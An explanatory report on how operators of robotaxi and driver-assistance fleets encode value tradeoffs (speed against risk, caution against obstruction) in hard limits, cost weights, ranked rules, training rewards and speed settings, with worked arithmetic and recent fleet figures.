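# Value tradeoffs in centrally controlled fleets of autonomous agents

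## What a fleet policy is and why small settings matter

A fleet policy is the software, settings and operating rules that one company uses to control how all the vehicles or agents in its fleet behave. The company that controls the policy is the operator, whether or not it built or owns the vehicles. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, and the Chinese search company Baidu runs another, called Apollo Go. Tesla has a newer robotaxi service and also sells software that drives customers' own cars while they watch the road. Companies can also control delivery drones, shared scooters and software agents centrally.

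In ordinary traffic, a city's million drivers each have slightly different views on how fast to take a wet bend or how small a gap to accept when turning left. Each driver answers for their own view through fines, insurance premiums and occasionally a criminal trial. Traffic law grew up around that arrangement and tolerates a wide range of habits, partly because a reckless driver endangers only the people nearby. When an operator sends out a software release, a small group of engineers and managers settles the same questions for every car, and none of them is in the car when the answer matters. But they decide deliberately and in advance, in a form that others could in principle examine, which is not true of human driving habits.

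An operator may run several software releases at once, because it tries new software on part of the fleet first or because older vehicles carry different sensors. Even then, the fleet has only a handful of distinct "drivers", where there used to be thousands.

### The layers of control

Much of a fleet policy lies outside the code that steers the vehicle. The driving software is at the centre of the policy, and it includes a planner that chooses the vehicle's path and speed over the next few seconds. The planner often uses a cost function, a formula that adds up weighted penalties for risk, delay, discomfort and rule-breaking.

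Separately from the driving software, the operator limits the districts, kinds of road and weather in which its vehicles drive. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Waymo's cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, as Sataua (2026) recounts in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Regulators often set an outer boundary, but the operator chooses its own limits within it, and not always on the basis of crash data. Tesla gave its Houston service area the outline of a rocket in October 2026 and had 34 cars to cover it, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*.

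The operator's servers also handle dispatch and routing. They assign a car to each request, choose its route and decide where it waits between passengers. These choices affect even people who never ride in a robotaxi. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September 2026, and nearly half of those miles were without a rider, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), which analyzed data from the state's utilities regulator.

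A fleet policy also covers the remote staff who help the cars. In the same quarter, Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times, or about four times per hundred rides. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes." The policy sets when a car should request help, what the staff may tell it to do, and how many of them are on shift. Staffing partly determines how long a stuck car blocks a lane.

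An operator can change each layer through remote updates, adjusting the planner's settings, shrinking the service area or rewriting the routing rules without touching any vehicle.

### The main fleets in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026. It plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 and to pay for them partly with $5 billion of new debt, as DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, mentions an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026.

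Waymo says it provides more than half a million rides a week. A year earlier, Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026. Waymo has repeated the half-million figure since March, so it is better read as a minimum than as a measurement. The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimates that Waymo's driverless cars were covering about 6 million miles a week in late November, up from 3.9 million in the second quarter. But more miles don't necessarily mean more rides. In California, where the regulator's data allow a check, Hubbard found that mileage rose 18% from the second quarter to the third while rides fell 3%.

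*百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's results, gives Apollo Go's autonomous distance as about 34 million kilometres for the third quarter of 2026 and more than 390 million in total, with operations or testing in 30 cities. Waymo covered about 54 million kilometres in California alone that quarter.

Tesla has two quite different fleets, so its numbers need more care. The large one is customers' own cars running Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla (2026) counted 1.48 million active subscriptions to the software in the second quarter of 2026. The count reached 1.74 million in the third quarter, 67% more than a year before, according to Tencent reporter 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. The small fleet is the driverless robotaxi service, which had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) by the end of September.

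In early December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving. To go from 2 million to 10 million in nine weeks, the total would have to grow about 20% a week. This is possible, since Tesla had reported double-digit weekly growth, but a broader way of counting would explain the jump just as well.

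Drone-delivery companies such as Zipline and Alphabet's Wing also direct their aircraft centrally, with one set of rules for where to fly and how low to descend over a customer's garden.

Tesla's two fleets differ legally as well as technically. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's cars, is hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within set limits. A driver-assistance system steers and sets the speed while a human stays legally responsible. Tesla's subscription software is a driver-assistance system, despite its name. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) includes the footnote "Active driver supervision required; does not make the vehicle autonomous".

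The police can fine the driver of a supervised Tesla, and an injured cyclist can sue them. The cyclist may also have a claim against the manufacturer if the software was defective, but the driver is the obvious first person to sue. In a car with an ADS and no driver, responsibility has to fall on a company, under rules that vary by jurisdiction. Tesla sets the following distance for several hundred times as many cars as Waymo does, yet its customers carry much of the legal responsibility for the outcome. They can brake or take the wheel when they dislike what the car is doing, so a supervised fleet's behavior depends on both the central policy and how much drivers correct it, which in turn depends on how closely they watch.

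### How a small setting adds up

Suppose an operator is considering a setting that makes its cars accept slightly smaller gaps when they turn across traffic. It saves twenty seconds per trip on average and adds one injury per 10 million trips. I made up these numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

A person who drives four times a day for sixty years makes about 88,000 trips. If that person adopted the new habit, the chance of it ever causing the extra injury would be below 1%. Drivers could not learn from their own experience that the habit is harmful, and an insurer could not detect the harm in one customer's record.

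For a fleet, the expected number of extra injuries per day is the number of trips per day multiplied by the added risk per trip. At a million trips a day that is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1, or one injury every ten days and about 36 a year. The same setting gives different results at other volumes:

| Fleet | Trips a day | One extra injury about every |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo at half a million rides a week | 71,000 | 140 days |
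| Waymo at a million rides a week | 143,000 | 70 days |
| A fleet making a million trips a day | 1,000,000 | 10 days |
| 1.74 million supervised cars, assuming two trips a day each | 3,480,000 | 3 days |

The benefit grows in the same proportion. Saving twenty seconds per trip over 10 million trips adds up to about 55,600 hours, or a little more than six years, of passengers' time. No engineering method can determine whether that is worth one injury. The answer surely depends on whether the injury is a sprained wrist or a broken spine, and on whether the injured person was among those who saved the time. Somebody at the operator still makes that judgment by choosing the setting, perhaps without having compared the time saved with the injuries. A setting that prevents one injury per 10 million trips is just as hard to notice and just as valuable at scale.

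Even the operator would have trouble seeing the effect in its own crash record. Suppose the fleet already injures 30 people per 10 million trips. At a million trips a day, it would injure about 1,095 people a year, and chance alone typically moves such a count up or down by about 33 (the square root of the expected number). The setting's 36 extra injuries are barely more than that, so the effect would still be uncertain after a full year of data from a fleet making fourteen times as many trips as Waymo makes now. Nothing else could change during that year either, and Reimer criticises Waymo's favourable safety statistics because the software and vehicles change constantly. People who choose settings with effects this small therefore have to estimate those effects beforehand, from simulation, test driving and near misses.

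### Shared errors and shared fixes

Central control also makes errors cluster, because every copy of the software tends to respond the same way to the same situation. The arithmetic so far leaves out this clustering and treats injuries as if they occurred one at a time.

Suppose a confusing row of traffic cones misleads one driver in a hundred. If three human drivers err independently, the chance that all three go wrong is one in a million. If the cars are three copies of one program and their sensors pick up much the same scene, the chance is closer to one in a hundred, since whatever misled the first car will probably mislead the other two. Both figures are idealised. Human errors cluster somewhat too, because the same cones confuse everyone, and two robotaxis never encounter a scene from quite the same angle or in quite the same traffic. These effects narrow the gap between the two cases,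 but it is still very wide.

Something like this happened on November 5, 2026, when three Waymo cars entered the same active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways and called their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and described them to KTVU as "recent freeway construction zone encounters" (*Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

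Waymo has a good safety record by its own figures, and a regulator looking only at average crash rates would have had little reason to act. But the fact that three cars made the same mistake suggests that the next car would have made it too, and that the outcome might have been much worse at a closure with workers standing in the lane.

Corrections spread through a fleet as quickly as errors do. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that after the California order, Waymo paused freeway rides in every market, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, far from the work zone in Burlingame. No police force could stop a bad habit among human drivers that way. Speed helps less when the correction is wrong or incomplete. Waymo had already paused freeway rides once in 2026, after similar incidents in May, and brought them back gradually from late July after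 making changes across the whole fleet. According to the department, its cars kept entering active construction zones despite those changes.

The episode also shows how one layer of control can substitute for another. While the driving software could not reliably handle closures, Waymo used its operating limits to keep the cars off freeways. The cars kept serving passengers on surface streets, so some trips that had used freeways presumably went past people's homes instead.

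### The tradeoffs that recur

The settings that operators choose for a fleet of automated vehicles shift small probabilities across millions of trips, affecting people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Many of these settings concern delay, blocked streets or noise as much as death. Popular discussion of automated vehicles often starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose whom a runaway vehicle will kill, but operators hardly ever face a choice like that.

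Four tradeoffs recur in fleet policies: speed against risk, caution against obstruction, passengers against people outside, and customers' convenience against neighbourhoods. The smaller gap in the example above gains speed by accepting more risk. A car that stops whenever its software is uncertain may protect its passengers but hold up a fire engine. A setting can reduce total injuries and still move some of the remaining danger from the people in the car to pedestrians and cyclists, who did not agree to the trip. A customer who wants a car within three minutes needs an empty one waiting nearby, possibly outside the home of someone trying to sleep.

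## Finding where the software makes the tradeoffs

The moral choices in automated driving lie mainly in the objectives that engineers write, as Roff argued in *The folly of trolleys* (2018). Many times a minute, a car's software estimates the uncertain results of possible actions and selects the one that scores best on its objective. Roff thought it sensible to question the engineers who chose that objective, but absurd to place a moral obligation on the car.

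A reviewer who wants to question them has to know where to look. Companies divide the work differently, but the usual pattern is something like this:

| Where the tradeoff sits | What it settles | Who usually edits it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits | What the car may never do, whatever the gain | Safety engineers, sometimes because a regulator insists | A written requirement, a constant in the code, occasionally a recall notice |
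| Cost-function weights | How much of one harm to accept for less of another | Planning engineers, often while tuning | A configuration file and its history of changes |
| Ranked rules | Which rule gives way when two conflict | Planning, safety and legal staff | An ordered list that a lay reader can follow |
| Settings offered to users | How much of the choice goes to the customer | Product managers write the menu, customers pick from it | The menu itself, release notes, trip logs |
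| Training data and rewards | What driving a neural network learns to copy or seek | Machine-learning engineers and the people who select and label data | Selection criteria, reward code and training records, if the operator keeps them |

### Hard limits

A hard limit removes options before the planner compares the rest. Examples are a speed cap, a ban on entering a coned-off lane or a minimum distance to the car in front. The planner can't break the limit however much time that would save, so the engineers make the entire value judgement when they decide where to set it.

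Hard limits are the easiest place to start because a reviewer can read them without understanding the rest of the software. For example, *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a guard that checks each command from a neural network against explicit traffic-safety rules and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one.

The driving-technology supplier Mobileye has published an unusually detailed hard limit, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. They started from five common-sense rules, of which the first is not to hit anyone from behind. To obey it, a car must keep a gap that is large enough for a bad case: the car in front brakes hard without warning, and the car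 behind takes a moment to respond, may even be speeding up during that moment, and then brakes until both have stopped. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The response time is ρ, and a is the most the rear car might accelerate during it. The rear car will brake at a rate of at least b_min, and the front car at a rate of at most b_max. The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it starts braking, and the third gives its stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car covers while it stops.

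Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If the engineers instead assume, for the same cars and road, that the rear car will brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.8 and the gap to 22.0 metres. The last column below shows how many cars an hour could use one lane if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

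| Assumption | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| Rear car will brake at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| Response takes 1 second | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

The 22-metre gap can lead to a crash if the assumption behind it is wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h.

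Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value for b_max covers more of what real drivers do but makes the car extremely defensive, and that an infinite value would stop traffic from flowing normally. They argue that regulators should set the parameters. Engineers can measure how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but how rare such braking must be before it is "reasonable" to ignore it depends on how much risk people will accept to keep traffic moving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is "fundamentally social", because it refers to what a particular society accepts.

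*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to show that cars following the RSS rules for speed and distance along a lane do not collide. The proof holds for whatever numbers the engineers supply, as long as other drivers stay within them, so engineers still have to use judgement in choosing those numbers.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, addressed these assumptions in its standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. The standard lists common driving scenarios and, for each, the behaviors of other road users that a safety model must make assumptions about. In its overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

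When a car follows another road user, the standard requires the model to assume a maximum for how hard that road user will brake. The standard gives this maximum as a symbol with no number, and its verification methods set no pass mark for a given scenario. The overview cites two regulations that contained numbers at the time. UN rules for automated lane keeping treated braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. German rules let a manufacturer assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², which gives the 45.4-metre gap in the table.

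Research on human behavior still leaves a wide range of speeds to choose from. In a companion review of 30 technical documents, the working group found average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for people crossing at junctions. The maximum for someone jaywalking was 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s, a world-class sprint, in others. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 3 metres from the car's path would reach that path in 1.7 seconds at 1.8 m/s, but in a quarter of a second at 12.4 m/s. A fleet that allowed for the higher speed would have to drive very slowly past every parked van.

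IEEE (2024) has since added a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find and validate suitable values. But according to IEEE's working group page, the 2846 standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. An operator that cites IEEE 2846 has told a reviewer which assumptions it considered, but the reviewer still needs the values and the reasons for them.

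### Weights and the exchange rate they imply

Within the hard limits, many planners choose by cost. A very simple cost function for one manoeuvre is

Cost = w_r × R + w_d × D

where R is the estimated probability of an injury, D is the delay in seconds, and w_r and w_d are the weights that engineers give to each. Real cost functions have more terms, and some research planners separate the risk to passengers from the risk to people outside.

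For example, a car might be waiting to turn across traffic. Going now carries an injury risk of 3 in 10 million. Waiting for the next gap takes 8 seconds and carries a risk of 1 in 10 million. If the software assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of delay and 50 million to an injury, the expected penalty is 15 for going and 5 + 8 = 13 for waiting, so the car waits. If an engineer lowers the injury penalty to 30 million, the totals become 9 for going and 3 + 8 = 11 for waiting, so the car goes.

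At an injury weight of 40 million, the two options tie. In general, the planner scores two options equally when the extra delay divided by the risk avoided equals w_r/w_d. This ratio is the planner's exchange rate, the number of seconds of delay it will accept to prevent one expected injury. Forty million seconds is about fifteen months. Any planner with a ratio below 200 million would favor the smaller-gap setting described earlier, which added one injury for every 200 million seconds of delay it saved.

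Software can contain an exchange rate between injury risk and other goals that nobody deliberately chose. For example, an engineer may cut the risk weight by 40% because test cars hesitate at junctions and passengers complain, then keep the new value because the simulated tests still pass. The engineer meant to fix the hesitation, but an injury now counts 40% less relative to the other goals. A single weight doesn't reveal this change, because decisions depend on the ratios between weights, and multiplying every weight by ten changes no decision. A reviewer needs to see all the weights together, their units and the history of changes, including the engineer's reason for each.

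Units often make the tradeoff hard to interpret. A planner may have no term for injuries and instead penalise coming within a set distance of a cyclist. The ratio is then in seconds of delay per metre of missing clearance. Converting it to seconds per injury requires an estimate of how much the risk of injury rises as clearance shrinks, which the operator may never have made.

The way engineers measure a penalty also affects the tradeoff. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving software, formal
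ises 19 driving objectives and writes the rule on clearance from other vehicles in two ways. One version counts only the worst moment of a drive, while the other adds up every shortfall. The first ranks a car that is often slightly too close above one that makes a single very close pass, and the second can reverse that ranking.

Exchange rates can also come from outside the company. Chang and colleagues note that the widely used benchmarks nuPlan and NAVSIM each combine collision avoidance, progress and comfort into a single weighted score. A team that tunes its planner to raise that score adopts the benchmark's exchange rate, perhaps without discussing it.

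### Ranked rules

Some engineers prefer to rank rules instead of weighing them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method used at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the parts supplier Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule has a measure of how badly a path breaks it, such as how long the car exceeds the speed limit. If every rule is ranked against every other, the planner first selects the paths that break the top rule least, then uses the second rule to choose among those, and so on. A car may cross a double line to avoid a crash because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line.

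The order of the rules in a rulebook can decide who gets hit. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, both moving slowly towards the car. One was going the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s with its braking capped, so it could not avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle. The second ranking spares a driver who did nothing wrong and protects the operator from liability, but it leads to a harder impact.

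A reviewer can follow an argument about a ranked list far more easily than one about weights, and the lists are fairly short. NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including one against scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They considered almost every priority below human safety open to discussion. On priorities concerning safety and liability, they wrote that "it should not be up to engineers to choose these important aspects", and they wanted a public debate followed by national or global regulation.

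If a strict ranking put any reduction in risk above any amount of progress, the car would never leave the depot, because every metre driven adds some risk of a collision. Engineers therefore need a threshold at which risk is low enough for the lower-ranked rules to count. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes newer rulebooks in which each rule has its own threshold and its own measure of risk, such as the average outcome or the worst case. These thresholds bring back much of the tradeoff that the ranking seemed to avoid, so a reviewer should ask for them along with the ranked list of rules.

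The running software may also depart from the list. To follow a ranking exactly, a planner has to solve one optimisation problem per level plus one more, possibly 10 to 100 times a second. Many engineers therefore approximate the ranking with a weighted sum that uses widely spaced weights, such as 100 for safety, 10 for legal rules and 1 for comfort. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), by Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, sets out the conditions under which a weighted sum gives the same answer as the ranking.

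Wide spacing was a poor guide. In nine of the eleven kinds of scenario that Hajieghrary and colleagues could calibrate, the weights they derived to reproduce the ranking were nearly equal across the levels. Where their analysis set a minimum for the comfort weight, it was about 89, while the usual scheme supplied 10. No single set of weights stayed valid throughout a drive, and the typical set stopped matching the ranking at the next sampling step. They tested a research prototype in simulation, so their numbers may not carry over to a commercial planner. But the result is a good reason to ask an operator whether its cars solve the ranked list or an approximation of it, and how often the two give different results.

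### Settings offered to users

An operator can let the person in the car make part of the choice, as Tesla does with its speed profiles. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), passengers of a simulated car can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or an emergency stop. Each request activates a different scoring formula, with tradeoffs the developers have already fixed. In fast mode, the score rises with speed up to the legal limit and turns negative above it.

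Buyers can make the same kind of choice when they pick a vehicle. In *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), Mobileye's technology chief, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, said the company's software could drive a sports car more aggressively and a minivan with the most emphasis on safety. He said it could also imitate each city's driving style, but "just because we can do it, doesn't mean that we should". He wanted regulators to decide whether they liked how people in their city drive now.

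People who choose a faster setting save time, while pedestrians and other drivers share the added risk but have no say in the choice. The range of options and the default therefore matter more to a reviewer than any one customer's selection. Trip logs should record which setting was active, because otherwise nobody can compare crash rates between settings.

### When one network does the driving

Looking in any of these places works only if the planner contains a number or a list that someone can find. An end-to-end system uses a single neural network to turn camera images into steering and speed. Training adjusts millions or billions of values inside the network, and none of them is a weight for risk or delay. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the approach as treating driving as one optimisation problem. With enough recorded driving, such models respond sensibly to construction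 zones and unusual pedestrians, although nobody programmed those responses or the tradeoffs the models make.

Many such systems learn by imitation, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) defines as copying the behavior of a human expert or an existing model. If the drivers in the recordings leave a one-second gap, the network will tend to leave one too. Engineers then shift the tradeoff by choosing which recordings to use. Dropping every clip with hard braking, or using more clips from drivers whom passengers rated highly, could change how the fleet takes a junction. Imitation also passes on slightly dangerous habits. These rarely end in a crash, so the recordings, like the drivers' own experience, almost never show the harm.

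Other systems learn from rewards, which are points that the training software gives for good outcomes. Rewards look more like a cost function, but their effect on the finished network is harder to predict. The passenger-request system just mentioned gives a strong penalty for breaking traffic rules, a moderate reward for a correct stop, and an equivalent penalty for an unnecessary stop, so that the car does not become too cautious. Suppose a needed stop earns 1 point, an unneeded stop loses 1, and driving on when the car should have stopped loses 10. Ignoring any reward for speed, stopping scores better on average whenever the chance that the stop is needed exceeds 1 in 12, or about 8%. If an engineer doubles the penalty for unneeded stops, the threshold rises to 2 in 13, or about 15%. The engineer has changed how likely it must be that someone is about to cross before the car should stop,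 although that number appears nowhere in the reward code. The trained network may also only roughly follow the rule that its rewards imply.

A reviewer of an end-to-end system therefore has to ask for the reward code, the criteria engineers used to select the training data, and comparisons of the fleet's behavior before and after each retraining.

Regulators have only begun to work on this. Japan raised it in a paper dated October 2, 2026, for the UN working group that writes rules for automated driving systems. According to the document catalogue GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wrote that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and rely less on detailed maps. It was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a system decides, that the system's behavior is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group identify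 and discuss the main issues, including possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and then amend the rules.

Those amendments could be years away. A successor group first meets in The Hague on December 7–11, 2026, and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. The group's terms of reference also call for technology-neutral rules, which could make it awkward to write requirements for one type of software.

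The Netherlands has suggested regulating how companies manage AI, including how they handle data, change models and monitor them in use. Such rules might require operators to keep the records a reviewer needs. But the proposal also aims to avoid requiring new approval for model updates, even though an update can change the tradeoff without anyone deciding to.

### Recovering the weights from behavior

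If nobody can read the weights, analysts can try to infer them from what the cars do. The main method is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the scoring formula that best explains a set of observed choices. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses a common version. For each moment of driving, the planner generates a set of candidate paths, and the researchers note which one comes closest to what the driver did. They model the probability of choosing path i as

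P(i) = exp(−cost of i) / sum of exp(−cost of j) over all candidates j

where each cost is a weighted sum of features of the path. The cheapest path is the most likely choice, but a driver sometimes takes a slightly worse one. The researchers then look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, with a small penalty on large weights.

The turn across traffic shows how this could reveal an exchange rate. If a fleet goes now half the time and waits 8 seconds half the time, the two options must score the same, which puts the ratio of the injury weight to the delay weight at 40 million seconds per injury. If it goes now 73% of the time, waiting scores one unit worse than going. This gives one equation with two unknown weights, so the analyst needs other turns with different delays and risks. Doubling both weights would raise the 73% to 88% without changing the ratio. Large weights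 may therefore mean only that a fleet is consistent, so an analyst should compare fleets by their ratios.

Many different scoring formulas can produce the same behavior, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) point out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring these formulas in travel research, adds that the inferred formula also reflects the effects of whatever the analyst left out. Someone who seems to prefer staying at home may have no childcare. A fleet that drives slowly past schools may put a high weight on children's safety, or it may be following a speed cap in its map. Fleets of these two kinds would behave differently if the city changed the speed limit.

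Perception errors can also be mistaken for value tradeoffs. A car may pass close to a cyclist because it failed to detect the cyclist or because its planner gives cyclists little weight. The recorded paths might look the same, but a detection failure calls for better sensors or training, while a low weight calls for a different policy.

Analysts can at least show how uncertain they are. *SocialTraj* (2025) predicts where another vehicle will go next by inferring its balance of safety, efficiency and comfort from its path so far. It keeps a probability distribution over possible balances and updates it as the vehicle moves. A reviewer could use the same approach to report a range for a fleet's exchange rate, and even a wide range would be informative.

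The operator can run a cleaner test than any outsider because it has the software. It can present the same simulated junction thousands of times, change only the size of the gap, and record the size at which the car starts to go. This rules out most other explanations for the car's choice, at least at the junctions the operator simulates. But the simulated traffic has to react as real traffic would, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may be wrong for another. A retrained network is a different policy, so the operator would have to recheck the simulator as well as the car.

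## Setting speed, assertiveness and respect for traffic law

Speed is the easiest part of a fleet policy to check from outside, because anyone with a radar gun can compare a car's speed with the posted limit. On many roads most drivers go a little over the limit, and police rarely stop them for it, but a fleet operator has to write a rule into its software. If that rule lets the cars exceed the limit, the company has decided in advance to break the law, perhaps thousands of times a day. Assertiveness, meaning how readily a car takes gaps, changes lanes or proceeds when others might have to react, raises the same problem but is harder to measure.

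### Three ways to choose a speed

An operator can keep its cars to the posted limit, have them match the surrounding traffic, or let users choose a style.

One advantage of the posted limit is that somebody other than the operator chose it. A city that wants slower streets can change the signs, and every car that obeys them slows down. On a street with one lane each way, a car at the limit also holds back the drivers behind it, so a large fleet might enforce the limit better than the police do. Cities already use central control this way when they cap the speed of shared scooters. But a limit is a maximum for good conditions, so it doesn't determine how fast a car should pass a line of parked cars that may have children behind them.

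Obeying the limit also requires the software to identify it correctly. In July 2026 the Belgian group johanna.be, which campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, drove about 400 km with Tesla's supervised software. The group's summary, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), reports that in Brussels the software exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h stretches and averaged 44 km/h where it did so. In many cases it recognised the 30 km/h sign and then showed the driver a limit of 50 km/h. At least some of the speeding therefore looks like an error in identifying the limit rather than a decision to ignore it.

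Tesla released its own study in September, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). Tesla said that its software does not speed excessively and that its cars match the traffic around them. Its cars could match traffic and still break the speed limit, as they would if most drivers in a 30 km/h zone drove at 44 km/h.

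People who favour matching traffic often argue that a slow car is dangerous in itself. Suppose freeway traffic averages 75 mph, with 20 cars per mile heading the same way. If one car keeps to 65 mph, about 200 cars an hour will overtake it (a 10 mph difference times 20 cars per mile), and each pass carries a small risk.

The best-known evidence for the claim is a 1964 study of American rural highways by David Solomon of the US Bureau of Public Roads. Solomon found that drivers well below or well above the average speed crashed more often per mile. But the crash speeds came largely from drivers and police, and the slow group included cars that were slowing to turn or were hit while waiting to turn. When later researchers removed turning cars, much of the extra risk at low speeds disappeared. In 1997 Craig Kloeden and colleagues reconstructed the speeds of cars in injury crashes in Adelaide's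 60 km/h zones and compared them with other traffic at the same places. The risk of such a crash roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above 60, and they found no clear increase for drivers who went slower.

The claim is somewhat persuasive for freeways, where the difference in speed can be large and overtaking can be constant, but weak for city streets, where robotaxis do most of their driving.

A fleet that matches the speed of traffic also influences that speed, and does so more as it grows, because human drivers adjust their speed to the cars around them.

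Letting users choose the speed is easiest to defend in a driver-assistance car, because the person who chooses it also pays the fine, though people outside the car still have no say.

### How harm rises with speed

A small increase in speed matters because the car travels further before it stops and hits harder if it fails to stop in time. Suppose a child steps out 14.5 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². From 25 mph, the car stops just short of the child, but from 27 mph it is still going almost 12 mph when it reaches the child.

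To estimate the effect across a whole road network, traffic researchers use the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson developed by studying changes in speed limits. It says that

casualties after / casualties before = (mean speed after / mean speed before)ⁿ

where the exponent n is larger for more serious outcomes. Rune Elvik, of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, combined the available studies in 2009 and estimated separate exponents for urban and residential roads, which remain in wide use.

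| Outcome on urban roads | Exponent | Increase when mean speed rises from 25 to 27 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3.0 | 26% |
| Serious injuries | 2.0 | 17% |
| Slight injuries | 1.1 | 9% |

The exponent for urban deaths is the least certain of the three because deaths are rare in any one city, and its margin of error is very wide. A 2019 update by Elvik and colleagues, covering all kinds of roads, found a steeper relation overall. With an exponent of 5, deaths would rise by 47% instead of 26%.

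The steeper figure may be more accurate for pedestrians. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a car at 44 km/h is nearly six times as likely to kill a pedestrian it hits as a car at 30 km/h. That corresponds to an exponent of about 4.7, whereas an exponent of 3 would make the ratio only 3.2. However, the WHO's figure covers only pedestrians whom a car has already hit, while the power model counts all road deaths, including those of people inside cars.

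### Two miles an hour over 100 million miles

Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 100 million miles on city streets, about what Waymo would cover in California in nine months at its recent rate. This takes 4,000,000 vehicle-hours at an average of 25 mph and about 3,704,000 at 27 mph. The higher speed saves about 296,000 hours in total, or 53 seconds per five-mile trip.

The added harm depends on how safe the fleet already was. In the table, the first fleet, at 25 mph, is involved in crashes that cause one death, 20 serious injuries and 200 slight ones per 100 million miles. These assumed rates are a rough guess at what human drivers in a large American city might have. The second fleet has a tenth of that risk. For both fleets, risk changes with speed according to the exponents above.

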